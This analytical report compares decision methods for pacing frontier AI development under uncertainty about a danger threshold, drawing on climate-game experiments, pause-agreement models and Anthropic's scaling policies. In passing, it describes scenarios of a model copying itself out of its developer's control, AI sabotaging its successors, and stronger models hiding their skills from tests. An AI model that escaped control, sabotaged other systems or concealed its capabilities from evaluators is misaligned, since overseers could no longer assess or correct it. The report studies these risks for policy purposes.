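Info-gap theory and RDM differ in ways that could matter in the example. An info-gap analyst needs an estimate and a requirement at the start, while an RDM analyst first finds the conditions under which a plan fails and only then considers how plausible they are. Info-gap theory counts all shortfalls equally and scores windfalls separately. RDM analysts often compare plans by regret, which puts missed gains and catastrophic losses on one scale. They can also compare plans under several quite different sets of odds, as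 with the four advisers, whereas an info-gap analyst can allow for an error around one estimated probability.

According to the draft, neither method strictly ranks the options, and both only summarize trade-offs to inform people's judgment. Sniedovich objected that this misrepresents info-gap theory, because Ben-Haim and Hall himself had described it as a way to rank decisions by robustness. He also complained that the draft didn't specify how it calculated the strategies' payoffs, so nobody could check the results. More importantly, he argued that a computer can easily test four strategies in all 2,662 futures, so there was no need to measure robustness only around an estimate.

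That argument favors RDM whenever analysts have the resources to simulate the whole range. The climate study's similar recommendations are also weak evidence that the methods would agree about AI. In the example, the size of L did not affect the info-gap plan with a requirement of 3, but scenario discovery identified L = 100 as the first condition for failure.

In the same modified climate model, planners who will give up a little expected value for much better worst cases should invest more in early emission cuts than planners who only maximize expected value. They should also pay more to reduce their uncertainty.

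### Proposals for AI

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the choice of a decision method for frontier AI as an unsolved problem, because developers must trade off competing objectives while many of the effects are hard to quantify.

Mengesha proposes robust decision making (RDM) as part of the answer to gaps in companies' safety policies. These policies have clear internal triggers, but they cover each type of hazard separately and are of little help when prevention fails. In one of the paper's scenarios, a model copies itself out of its developer's control but then fails to improve itself. Mengesha argues that no existing policy has an explicit trigger and response for such an ambiguous state.

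The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios, chosen by an independent panel with rotating members. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file plans in advance, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority would compare the filings to find gaps and conflicts. A company could also post a bond that it would lose if its declared trigger occurred and it did nothing.

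To deter executives from overriding alarms, the bond in the example would have to cost them more than they expect to gain from one further step. But companies have reasons to resist such a scheme. Mengesha notes that vague commitments preserve their bargaining power, and that without continuous funding, indicators decay into periodic check-ins that give no early warning.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* recommends that governments use RDM to choose which emergency capabilities to build, since any broad set of AI scenarios will call for more than a government can afford. The paper gives priority to capabilities that are useful in many futures and to cheap protection against the worst futures. It warns that without such a process, governments may just react to whichever risk is getting attention.

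*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) applies similar reasoning to predictions of when AI will match people at most work. It advises decision-makers to use forecasts to organize scenarios rather than to optimize for one date, and to tie policy changes to observable events. Such events include AI systems completing weeks-long software projects on their own and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

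These would be natural signposts for a pacing plan, but a signpost is useful only if it appears before the danger threshold. If half-automated research already gave AI systems the chance to sabotage their successors, a developer that waited for the 50% mark to slow down would act too late. Analysts can use RDM to expose this problem if they include futures in which the signpost appears only after the threshold.

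RAND's *Managing AI's Economic Future* (Sytsma, 2025) applies RDM to a different question about AI, namely how governments can encourage growth without much more inequality. The study distinguishes horizontal automation, which displaces people from tasks, from vertical automation, which improves processes that machines already perform. Sytsma simulated 81 packages of incentives and disincentives in thousands of futures, varying the speed of automation, the gains in productivity and how far tasks depend on one another.

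All the best packages strongly encouraged vertical automation, whichever goal Sytsma used to judge them. Whether to encourage horizontal automation as well depended mainly on how hard new tasks are to automate and how quickly automation spreads by itself. Many packages could achieve moderate growth, but higher growth targets required more specific policies and technological conditions. Info-gap analysis shows the same trade-off.

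### What a study of pacing would need

Sytsma's futures differ in growth and inequality, and none of them turns on a danger threshold. A study of how fast to raise AI capability would need a different model:

| List | In the example | In a study of pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainties | Threshold location, miss rate, loss | Also the detection lag, the effect of a month of safety research and the speed of rivals |
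| Levers | Testing, ceiling | Also pace, pauses, access restrictions and the share of computing power for safety |
| Relationships | Payoff is x or −L | How computing power and AI assistance raise capability, and how capability and safeguards together determine danger |
| Measures | Payoff | Probability of catastrophe, delay in benefits, lead over rivals |

Companies have records of computing power and test scores, and they could plant skills in models to measure how often tests miss them. The relationship between capability and danger is much harder to estimate. The carbon study kept only futures that reproduced fifty years of economic history, which ruled out many combinations of parameters. Analysts could check a model of AI development against past growth in capability in the same way, but there has been no AI catastrophe against which to check its estimates of danger. The range of futures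 would therefore stay very wide, and many plans would fail somewhere in it.

Gan's model of risk ceilings and deadlines would be a good starting point because it connects computing power, safety research and monthly danger. An RDM study could vary the productivity of safety research, the danger of the final model and the useful life of early research together, then search for the combinations that make a plan fail. It could test Gan's policy of spending the first year on safety alongside plans that start the pause only when a signpost appears.

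### Hidden odds

Critics can object that choosing the futures means choosing probabilities without admitting it. The adaptive plan failed in 33% of the 80 futures. If the analysts had instead used miss rates of 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1% and 5%, it would have failed in only four of the 80, or 5%, although neither the plan nor the world had changed. Counting futures gives each of them equal weight, so it has the same weakness as equal odds. Sytsma's measure of robustness, the probability of a good outcome across the scenarios, is open to this objection.

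The objection has less force against scenario discovery. In both sets of futures, the plan can fail at L = 100 once the miss rate reaches 5%, and it never fails at 1%. The analysts can report these conditions and let others judge how likely they are. They can also show how the choice changes with the odds, as with the advisers. But someone still has to decide how far each range extends. If the analysts test no miss rate above 1%, they will see no failures, and no algorithm can find the failure conditions they left out.

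### Missing surprises

A harder problem is that all the futures come from the same model, which may be wrong. In all 80 futures, the miss rate stays constant as the developer climbs. Suppose instead that stronger AI models are better at hiding their skills, so the miss rate is 1% at level 2 and doubles with every level. At L = 100, testing with a ceiling of 9 would have an expected value of 4.58 if the miss rate stayed at 1%, so a developer that measured the rate only once, at level 2, would approve the plan. If the rate doubles with every level, the expected value is −11.5.

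Once somebody thinks of this possibility, the analysts can add it to the model and revise the plan. Suppose the developer remeasures the miss rate at every level and applies the limit for a single step. Rates of 1%, 2% and 4% are acceptable, but the 8% rate at level 5 is not, so the developer stops there at the latest. This plan has an expected value of about 3.3.

Defenders of RDM can reply that every decision method depends on what people have thought of, and that RDM at least makes them search for counterexamples. The algorithm that did this search in the carbon study could vary only the parameters already in its model. Analysts can look further by using several models with different structures and by inviting critics to propose their own futures. A developer can also stop after any result it can't explain with its model, even one nobody listed as a signpost. Stopping this way would help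 with surprises that give some warning, but not with a danger threshold that the developer crosses while every test looks normal.

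## Several developers facing the same unknown threshold

So far, this report has considered one developer's decision about how far to go. In reality, several companies are raising the capability of their models at once, and any of them could cross the danger threshold. A rival can change a single developer's worst case, as it did under maximin. When developers compete, uncertainty about the threshold can also remove each one's reason to hold back, even when all of them would be better off if everyone held back.

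### A two-developer calculation

Suppose two developers can each take one or two steps, and the total number of steps determines whether they cross the danger threshold. The total might matter if attackers can combine the abilities of both developers' models. Each developer's payoff is the number of steps it took, unless they cross the threshold, in which case each receives −4.

If both know that the threshold is at 2.5, one step each is safe. A developer that took a second step would lower its payoff from 1 to −4, so it holds back as long as it expects the other to do the same. If it expects the other to take two steps, they will cross the threshold whatever it does, and it has no reason to hold back. The developers can therefore stay below the threshold without a regulator, but they have to trust each other to do so.

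Now suppose they know only that the threshold is at one of the eight locations from 2.5 to 9.5, with equal odds. A developer's expected payoff is then:

| | Other developer takes one step | Other developer takes two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one step | 1 | 0.375 |
| Takes two steps | 1.25 | 0.5 |

Each developer does better by taking two steps, whatever the other does, so both take two. Each then expects 0.5, half of what it would get if both had stopped at one. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the other developer stops at one, the second step has only a one in eight chance of crossing the threshold, and the developer that takes it keeps the whole gain but shares any loss equally with the other. When both knew the threshold was at 2.5, the same step was certain to cause the disaster, so even a selfish developer had no reason to take it.

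The choice also depends on how much the developer itself would lose. If that loss is above 6, taking one step is better whatever the other developer does. With a loss of 100, a second step would lower a developer's expected payoff from 1 to −10.75, so both would stop after one step even without knowing where the threshold is. Losses to others don't affect the choice, so a company that would lose 4 in a catastrophe still takes the second step even if everyone else would lose 100.

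### Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments

The economist Scott Barrett worked out this effect for climate treaties in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (2013). The paper finds that when countries know the threshold, the threat of catastrophe can keep them to a treaty without any other penalty, provided that avoiding the catastrophe is worth much more than it costs.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested the theory on 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, who played in groups of ten. Students held back by buying chips with their own money. Each could buy ten chips at 10 cents and ten more at €1, and every chip bought earned each member of the group 5 cents. If the group bought too few, every member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group total and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding.

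Half of the 40 groups knew that they needed 150 chips to avoid a loss, and 18 of those 20 bought enough. The rest knew only that the number was between 100 and 200, with every number equally likely. All 20 of these groups suffered the loss. Sixteen had bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding it, and the other four had at least an 80% risk of it. When the loss was fixed at €15, groups bought 151 chips on average if they knew the threshold and 77 if they didn't. The groups that didn't know the threshold had proposed and pledged more than those that did, but 82% of their players then bought less than they had pledged.

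The prices explain most of this. If the threshold is known to be 150 and the other nine players buy 15 chips each, a player who skips the last five saves €4.75 and loses €15. If the threshold is uncertain, one more €1 chip lowers the risk by at most one percentage point, which is worth up to 15 cents to the buyer, and the chip earns them another 5 cents. The buyer therefore pays €1 for a return of at most 20 cents, although the chip is worth up to €2 to the group as a whole.

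Groups still cooperated when only the size of the loss was uncertain. All ten groups that knew the threshold but could lose anything from €10 to €20 bought enough chips. This suggests that AI developers could disagree somewhat about how bad a catastrophe would be and still cooperate, although the experiment varied the loss only moderately and kept its average the same.

How precisely would the players have to know the threshold? A chip that costs 95 cents after its 5-cent return is worth buying if it reduces the expected loss by at least that much. With a loss of €15, the range of possible thresholds can therefore be at most 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips wide. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested ranges on both sides of this limit, with ten groups for each:

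| Possible thresholds | Average chips per group | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150.9 | 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 153.5 | 4 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 117.4 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 112.9 | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 77.2 | 0 | 18% |

The first and last rows come from the 2012 experiment. With a range of 10 chips, the six groups that weren't certain to avoid the loss had a 30% to 80% chance of avoiding it. With a range of 20, no group reached even the lowest possible threshold, so cooperation collapsed somewhere between these two widths, as the theory predicts.

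AI developers may not need to locate the danger threshold this precisely, because the limit depends on the loss and on the cost of restraint. If the loss had been €150, the formula would have given a limit of 158 chips, and even the widest range in the experiment would have been narrow enough.

### Unknown odds and late warnings

The students knew the odds, which AI developers don't. *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2014) is closer to the AI case. Its 180 students played in groups of six. Each started with €40 and paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund ended below the threshold, everyone in the group lost 90% of their remaining money.

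Some groups knew the threshold was €120. Others knew it was one of 13 values from €0 to €240, all equally likely. For a third set of groups, one ball drawn at the end from a set of 52 determined the threshold. A student who didn't know the purpose had distributed the balls among the 13 values in any way they liked, so not even the experimenters knew the odds.

| What the group knew | Average fund | Groups that reached €120 |
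|---|---|---|
| The threshold | €121 | 10 of 10 |
| The odds | €101 | 2 of 10 |
| Neither | €83 | 0 of 10 |

With equal odds, a fund of €100 gives the group its highest expected payoff, because money spent on protection leaves less to protect. The drop from €121 to €101 therefore isn't necessarily a failure to cooperate. The further drop to €83 is weaker evidence than it looks, because only ten groups played each version and the difference between known and unknown odds was not statistically significant once Dannenberg and colleagues controlled for the groups' first proposals and first payments.

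When nobody knew the odds, a group's payments in the first round predicted its later payments much better than its proposals did. The group that ended with the smallest fund, €26, had paid €6 in the first round, while the one that ended with €118 had paid €14. Early payments may have built trust, or they may just show which groups had more cooperative members. If they build trust, a developer that has already accepted a delay that sets it back would do more to persuade its rivals to slow down than one that promises to slow down later.

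In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) ran a similar ten-round game with 240 people in Australia. Groups had an average probability of avoiding the loss of 90% when they knew the threshold and 42% when it could be anywhere from $0 to $240. Uncertainty was less damaging than in the one-round games, perhaps partly because players could see one another's payments.

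Some groups received a surprise warning halfway through that narrowed the range of possible thresholds. Narrowing it to $84–$156 didn't help. Narrowing it to $108–$132 raised payments and brought the probability of avoiding the loss up to 61%, though the change in probability was not statistically significant. Even then, only two of the ten groups paid the $132 that would have made them safe, although split equally this was just $2 more per player than $120.

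*Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* (Hurlstone, White and Newell) reports a larger experiment, with 750 people in groups of five. Uncertainty made no significant difference to contributions when the average threshold was half of everything the players owned, but lowered them when the average was three quarters. Other groups learned halfway through that they would need about 150 tokens instead of 100. They contributed much more after this warning, but their results suggest that such a warning may come too late for groups to reach the new target. A developer that plans to slow down once it sees a signpost could have the same problem.

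### From students to companies and states

Barrett and Dannenberg assigned students to the different versions at random, so their experiments are good evidence that uncertainty about a threshold can itself destroy cooperation. They are much weaker evidence of how large the effect would be among companies or states. A student risked €15 in an anonymous game that counted only once. An AI company might risk its existence, which should make it more careful, and it deals with the same rivals for years. Companies and states can also inspect one another, sign contracts and punish breaches, while the students could only make announcements.

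Other differences make cooperation harder for AI developers. Students who held back lost money, but nobody could use their restraint to overtake them. An AI developer that slows down may lose customers to a rival, and a state may lose a military advantage.

Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when the threshold is too uncertain, countries need to create their own penalties. Their example is the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer partly by restricting trade with countries that stayed out. If one AI firm accelerates, its rivals could penalize it by speeding up too.

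### Pacing without a government

Fudenberg and Koh ask when this threat is enough in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026). In their model, two firms can each choose any speed from zero to one at every moment, while a safety threshold rises at a fixed speed s, also between zero and one. There is no risk while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm is above it, both face a risk of catastrophe that can grow with that firm's distance above the threshold. A catastrophe permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profits rise by a for each level it gains and fall by a smaller amount b for each level its rival gains.

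The firms race if both always move at full speed. They pace if both stay exactly on the threshold and rise with it. Suppose that the risk is a constant λ a year whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold. The outcome then depends on two cutoffs:

- If λ is below (1 − s)(a − b), the firms can't sustain permanent pacing.
- If λ is between (1 − s)(a − b) and (1 − s)a, both pacing and racing can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other.
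- If λ is above (1 − s)a, pacing can last, but always racing is no longer a stable pattern.

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth that both firms get by racing instead of pacing. If the yearly risk is below this cutoff, racing is more profitable for both. The upper cutoff is the profit growth that a leading firm gives up if it slows down alone. It is higher because the rival's progress reduces the firm's profits whether or not the firm slows down.

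For example, suppose a year at full speed raises a firm's own profits by about 20% and lowers its rival's by about 10%, and safety advances at half of full speed. The cutoffs are 5% and 10% a year. Two firms facing a 4% yearly risk of catastrophe would race, although most people would consider that risk far too high. The firms count only their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to society. Faster safety progress would also help. If safety advanced at 90% of full speed, the cutoffs would fall to 1% and 2%.

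Between the cutoffs, the firms can sustain pacing if each threatens to race forever once the other stops pacing. But if each expects the other to race, they can also get stuck in a race that both would prefer to avoid. If the leader starts far above the threshold, it keeps racing because waiting for safety to catch up costs it too much. This resembles Liski and Salanié's fatalism, except that here the leader chooses not to wait because it wants to protect its profits.

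The threat works less well if firms can hide their progress. In the example, suppose firms discount future profits at 15% a year and discover a rival's acceleration only after a delay. By Fudenberg and Koh's formula, firms can sustain pacing at a yearly risk of 6% if the delay is no longer than about two years. At 5.2%, the limit is only about five months, because pacing is barely better than racing and even a small secret lead is worth taking. Above the upper cutoff, firms can sustain pacing with any delay. Outside evaluators who track companies' internal models could shorten the delay.

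In this model, both firms always know where the safety threshold is, and only the timing of a catastrophe above it is uncertain. The results therefore correspond to the known-threshold games, where cooperation was easiest. If the location were unknown, a firm that sped up could claim to be still below the threshold, and its rival wouldn't know whether to respond. The firms could instead agree on a published speed limit and treat any faster progress as a breach. The threat of a race might then be enough to enforce the limit, depending on how dangerous each firm thought a race was.

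### How long an agreement can last

A pause gives developers time to look for the danger threshold, but only as long as rivals keep to it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies a pause between two countries, one six months behind the other. Both stop capability research and continue safety research, while their computing power keeps doubling every six months. If the follower secretly resumes capability research, the leader has to discover this and restart before the follower catches up.

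At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up. This is longer than the original six-month gap because the follower learns much of what it knows from the leader and has less left to learn as it gets closer. After a year of growth in computing power, the follower would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7. The leader's time to respond shrinks even though the difference in capability between the countries hasn't changed.

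A shorter response time makes cheating more attractive unless the countries pay for more monitoring. In Gan's example, a country's payoff is 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, and 1 if both race or its cheating is discovered in time. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of timely discovery reaches (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1), or about 32%. Neither country will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring, because avoiding the race gains it only 1.5. At the assumed monitoring cost, spending that much gives a 32% chance of timely discovery only if the response time is at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months after 18.9 months, and the countries would then no longer agree to continue the pause.

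Several changes would move this date:

| Change | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Both countries do equal safety research, with verification | 25.5 |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |

Countries of similar strength have even less time. If the follower is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months to catch up, so the agreement can't begin unless monitoring becomes cheaper. For comparison, the AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause between the United States and China.

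Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so these dates aren't forecasts. An especially important assumption in the example is that overtaking the paused leader is decisive. In Gan's simulation, however, the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced AI first. If only the final lead matters, the follower gains much less by cheating.

Very high stakes made restraint easier in the two-developer calculation, but they can also make an agreement harder to enforce. When Gan uses the simulation's own risks, a race at the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would then rather keep waiting than restart in response to cheating, so its threat to restart isn't credible. The threat becomes credible once about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly, and the agreement can hold only from then until month 10.4.

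The deadline exists because computing power keeps growing during the pause. If the countries also agreed to stop adding chips, the follower's catch-up time would stay at 12 months.

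## Decision rules implied by company scaling policies

Without an agreement between developers, each company decides for itself when to slow down or stop, and it writes those decisions into its scaling policy. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since 2023, and none of them names a decision rule. The company writes instead of "acceptable levels" of risk, of a "strong argument" for safety, and of risks "justified by corresponding benefits". But many clauses tell the company what to do when it doesn't know something, and those can be compared with the five rules:

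| Clause in Anthropic's policy | In force | Closest rule | Where the fit fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test early enough to leave a sixfold margin of computing power | 2023–2024 | Info-gap theory | Nobody could measure the margin |
| Treat a model as past a policy threshold unless tests show that it is well below | 2024–2026 | Maximin | The response is stronger safeguards, not always stopping |
| Explain whether the benefits justify the risks | Since 2026 | Expected value | No probabilities and no cutoff |
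| Take into account how little risk the company adds to what rivals already cause | Since 2026 | Expected value | Treats rivals' behavior as fixed |
| Review past decisions in the light of new information | Since 2026 | Minimax regret | Covers only decisions to go ahead |
| Delay when far ahead of rivals, or when all close rivals are careful | Since 2026 | None | It is a strategy toward rivals |

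### The sixfold buffer of 2023

Anthropic's first policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. The company placed its own models at ASL-2 and promised to pause training before a model's capabilities outgrew its safeguards. To keep that promise, it had to recognize a threshold before a model reached it. Anthropic conceded that it might overshoot, because developers train models in discrete sizes and serious tests take a long time.

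Anthropic's solution was a safety buffer measured in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power a model would have needed if training methods had never improved. The company would test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months. It aimed to design tests that would trigger a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase below the policy threshold.

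Suppose a model falls just short of setting off the alarm. By the next test its effective compute has grown fourfold, which is two thirds of the amount at the threshold. A further increase by a factor of 6/4, or 1.5, would take it there. That factor has to cover any training that continues during the tests, as well as any mistake about the size of the buffer. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it lasts

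12 × ln 1.5/ln 9 ≈ 2.2 months.

If the rate of progress doubles, so that effective compute grows 81-fold a year instead of 9-fold, the remaining safety margin lasts 1.1 months. Later versions of the policy allowed about a month for a full round of tests, which would have used up nearly all of that time. Anthropic anticipated that more dangerous levels might require a test at every doubling of effective compute. The remaining margin would then be a factor of 3, which lasts six months at the slower growth rate and three months at the faster one.

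The factor of 1.5 is the plan's robustness in the info-gap sense. But info-gap theory starts from a required result, while Anthropic fixed the margin first and accepted whatever capability followed. This order is safer because a demand for more capability can't shrink the margin.

The 2023 policy also resembles the adaptive plans of robust decision making, since it specified in advance how to respond to each test result. If a test triggered a warning before the next level's safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and check whether the test had been too sensitive. If so, the company would write new tests; otherwise, training would stay paused until the safeguards were in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and consider deleting them. The company also committed to managing its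 finances so that it could afford a pause. However, the policy doesn't call for testing the plan in simulated futures.

Anthropic made one exception. It could imagine substantially loosening its restrictions if, for example, a rogue state was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. When either choice could end in catastrophe, maximin favors the one with the less bad worst outcome, even if the difference is slight. To use the exception, Anthropic would have to consult governments and explain its decision publicly as far as possible.

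### Why Anthropic dropped the buffer

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect in October 2024, dropped the sixfold buffer after one year. In a review of that year, Anthropic admitted that it hadn't designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer and had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Some tests also left out basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, such as letting it reason step by step.

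The company said it dropped the number because the science of evaluation was too immature to predict the precise buffer confidently, and it asked for informal forecasts instead. It also lengthened the calendar interval between tests from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to test often rather than thoroughly.

Sniedovich objected to info-gap theory on the grounds that a margin around an estimate is no more trustworthy than the estimate. Anthropic in effect accepted this about its own margin. But testing still took time in October 2024, so the company still needed a margin. It could have responded to its doubts by testing more often. If the real buffer might be only threefold, testing at every doubling would have left the same factor of 1.5 to spare. This would have required twice as many tests, and the company was already struggling to do them well.

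Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) keeps parts of the earlier buffer without specifying a number. It includes some margin for the chance that someone steals or modifies a model in the months after its tests. It also lets the executive in charge of the policy limit further training if a model is only just below a threshold.

In 2024, Anthropic thought the risk of going without a measured buffer was minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, though it added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists possible sudden changes in relevant capabilities and propensities with scale as a limitation of its misalignment analysis. That possibility undermines the 2024 reasoning, but the current policy still has no measured buffer and says only that earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be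 sensible.

### Dangers that nobody can rule out

In place of a number, Anthropic required itself to show that a model was unlikely to reach any relevant policy threshold. It had to map the most likely threats, gather strong test evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, try as hard as a realistic attacker would to draw out those skills, and forecast how results might improve before the next round of tests. If Anthropic couldn't show this, it would act as though the model had passed the threshold. In a footnote, the company anticipates that there may be a long period when it can't show that models are close to a threshold but also can't rule out the risk.

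This is close to maximin, because evidence that a danger was less likely didn't reduce the company's obligations until it was strong enough to rule the danger out.

The policy departs from maximin by excluding some possibilities. Anthropic only had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold without "surprising advances" in widely accessible methods. Someone has to judge which advances count as surprising, because the policy doesn't define this with a probability. The ASL-3 security standard also excludes the most dangerous thieves. It covers criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, but not state programs that target Anthropic specifically, and in May 2025 the company excluded sophisticated insiders as well. Anthropic reasoned that the biological threat at this level came mostly from large numbers of users getting around safeguards, and much less from theft, which is a judgment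 about likelihood that maximin doesn't allow.

Anthropic applied the burden of proof later that month, when it released Claude Opus 4 and activated its ASL-3 safeguards without having established that the model had passed the threshold for helping to make weapons. The company calls this a precautionary approach, but that doesn't mean it was using maximin.

Suppose that a developer at level 3 can pay half a unit for safeguards that prevent the catastrophe. With them it receives 2.5 wherever the danger threshold is. Without them it receives 3 or −L. Maximin favors the safeguards. Expected value also favors them if the probability of having crossed the threshold is above

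0.5/(3 + L),

which is 0.5% at L = 100 and 7% at L = 4. A developer that has tried and failed to rule out the danger will often put the probability higher than that. When protection is cheap, the two rules usually agree, and Anthropic later wrote that it had been able to implement the ASL-3 safeguards at reasonable cost.

Maximin and expected value can favor different choices when safeguards greatly reduce the payoff. If safeguards reduce it by two units, a developer that uses them at level 3 receives 1, which is less than the 2 it gets by staying at level 2, so maximin favors staying. With L = 4, expected value favors going to level 3 without safeguards if the risk of crossing the threshold is below 1/7. The 2025 policy was closer to maximin in this case. If Anthropic could implement neither the required safeguards nor an equally protective substitute, it would withdraw the model or delete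 its weights, and it would pause training of models at least as capable. The company expected that this would rarely be necessary.

### The zone of ambiguity

By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests that the company could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". The company supported an extensive laboratory trial to resolve the question, but the results were still ambiguous, especially because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended, which left evidence only about the older ones.

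Anthropic faced a similar problem with automated research. On February 10, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the relevant threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, although the policy didn't require one below the threshold.

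A company in this position that keeps to the "cannot rule out" rule must soon move to the next level of safeguards. Anthropic had never fully defined the safeguards for that level and suspected that it couldn't implement some of them alone. RAND had described its own highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the next level so that it was easy to meet, but decided that this would undermine the policy's intended spirit. Two weeks after the Opus 4.6 determination, it replaced the policy with version 3.

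The new version requires a risk report every three to six months, in which the company explains whether and why the benefits justify the risks it has identified. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that the aim is for the benefits of its models to exceed their costs for the world at large. This has the form of an expected-value rule because it weighs gains and losses on one scale. The August 2026 risk report uses some of the same vocabulary, and one of its main claims is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, it also includes a section on the benefits of Anthropic operating as a frontier company.

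The policy doesn't require the numbers needed to calculate this. With L = 100, the third step in the example is worth taking if the risk is 0.5% but not if it is 1.5%, and "very unlikely" in a report could mean either. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an essay on LessWrong, notes that Anthropic formalized its argument about misalignment more than its arguments about weapons and automated research. For weapons and automated research, it is even harder to tell what evidence would have changed the company's decision.

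One clause of version 3 somewhat resembles minimax regret. When Anthropic starts using certain models internally between two reports, the next report must discuss whether that decision still appears reasonable in light of new information. Minimax regret also counts the loss from holding back a model that would have been safe, but the clause covers only decisions to go ahead, so the company doesn't have to report that loss.

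### Counting only the added risk

Version 3 also covers the case where risk is high across the whole industry. Anthropic may then justify going ahead partly with a "marginal risk analysis", an argument that its own systems add relatively little to the risk that other developers' systems unavoidably cause. If it does, it must compare its safeguards with its competitors', set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major role, the report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects most of the board. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms.

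Anthropic's 2023 policy excluded the argument that it is acceptable for a model to pose a catastrophic risk if a competitor's model does. In a footnote, the policy defined its safety levels without counting other companies' language models, to avoid a "race to the bottom".

A calculation shows what the footnote protected against. Suppose that two developers each choose between level 2 and level 5. The more capable of them determines whether they cross the danger threshold, and if they do, both receive −100. With equal odds over the eight locations, one developer's expected payoff is:

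| | Rival stops at 2 | Rival goes to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at 2 | 2 | −36.25 |
| Goes to 5 | −34.375 | −34.375 |

If the rival goes to level 5, the risk is three in eight whatever the developer does. By following, the developer adds no risk and gains three units if the threshold turns out to be higher. This marginal analysis is correct, but the rival can make the same one about the developer. Both then go to level 5 and expect −34.375 each, although each would have had 2 at the lower level. The size of the catastrophe doesn't deter the developer from following, because once the rival has gone ahead, the loss from a catastrophe is the same whether or not the developer follows.

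The argument also depends on the second developer adding little risk of its own. It may add risk through flaws specific to its models or by prompting its rival to hurry. In the example, following is no longer worthwhile if it raises the probability of crossing by more than 1.875/105, or about 1.8 percentage points. A company would need to estimate its own contribution very precisely to know that it was below this limit.

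### Delays that depend on competitors

Anthropic still commits to delaying in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning those past its threshold for automated research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to have one. It will then delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make the same argument about theirs. It will then delay until its own protection is at least as good.

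None of the five rules produces these commitments. They are closer to the strategies in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a firm holds back as long as the other does. The commitments apply where Anthropic loses least by delaying, either because it has no close rival or because every close rival is also being careful. They don't require Anthropic to delay when a careless rival is close behind, the situation that worried it enough to rewrite the policy.

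These commitments also reverse the effect of uncertainty. The 2025 policy required a company to take more precautions if it didn't know whether its model was dangerous. Now a company that doesn't know what its competitors are doing has no duty to delay, because the duty begins only when it has clear or strong evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell whether either situation applies. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases as well, and in April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to do so.

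### The dispute over version 3

Anthropic gives other reasons for the change besides its argument about careless developers setting the pace. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but a company that isn't sure whether it has crossed one has a weak case. Governments had also moved slowly, and the political climate had shifted toward competitiveness and growth. Anthropic credits the earlier versions with pushing it to build better filters against weapons-related requests, and it expects public goals that it grades itself on to keep up some of that pressure. The history of the buffer somewhat supports its case for flexibility, since fixed deadlines had made its tests worse.

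GovAI recounts that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't implement adequate safeguards before the next level. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that the rewrite broke promises that many people had based important decisions on. He expects the new version to have some influence on what Anthropic does, but he regards flexibility as its fundamental design principle.

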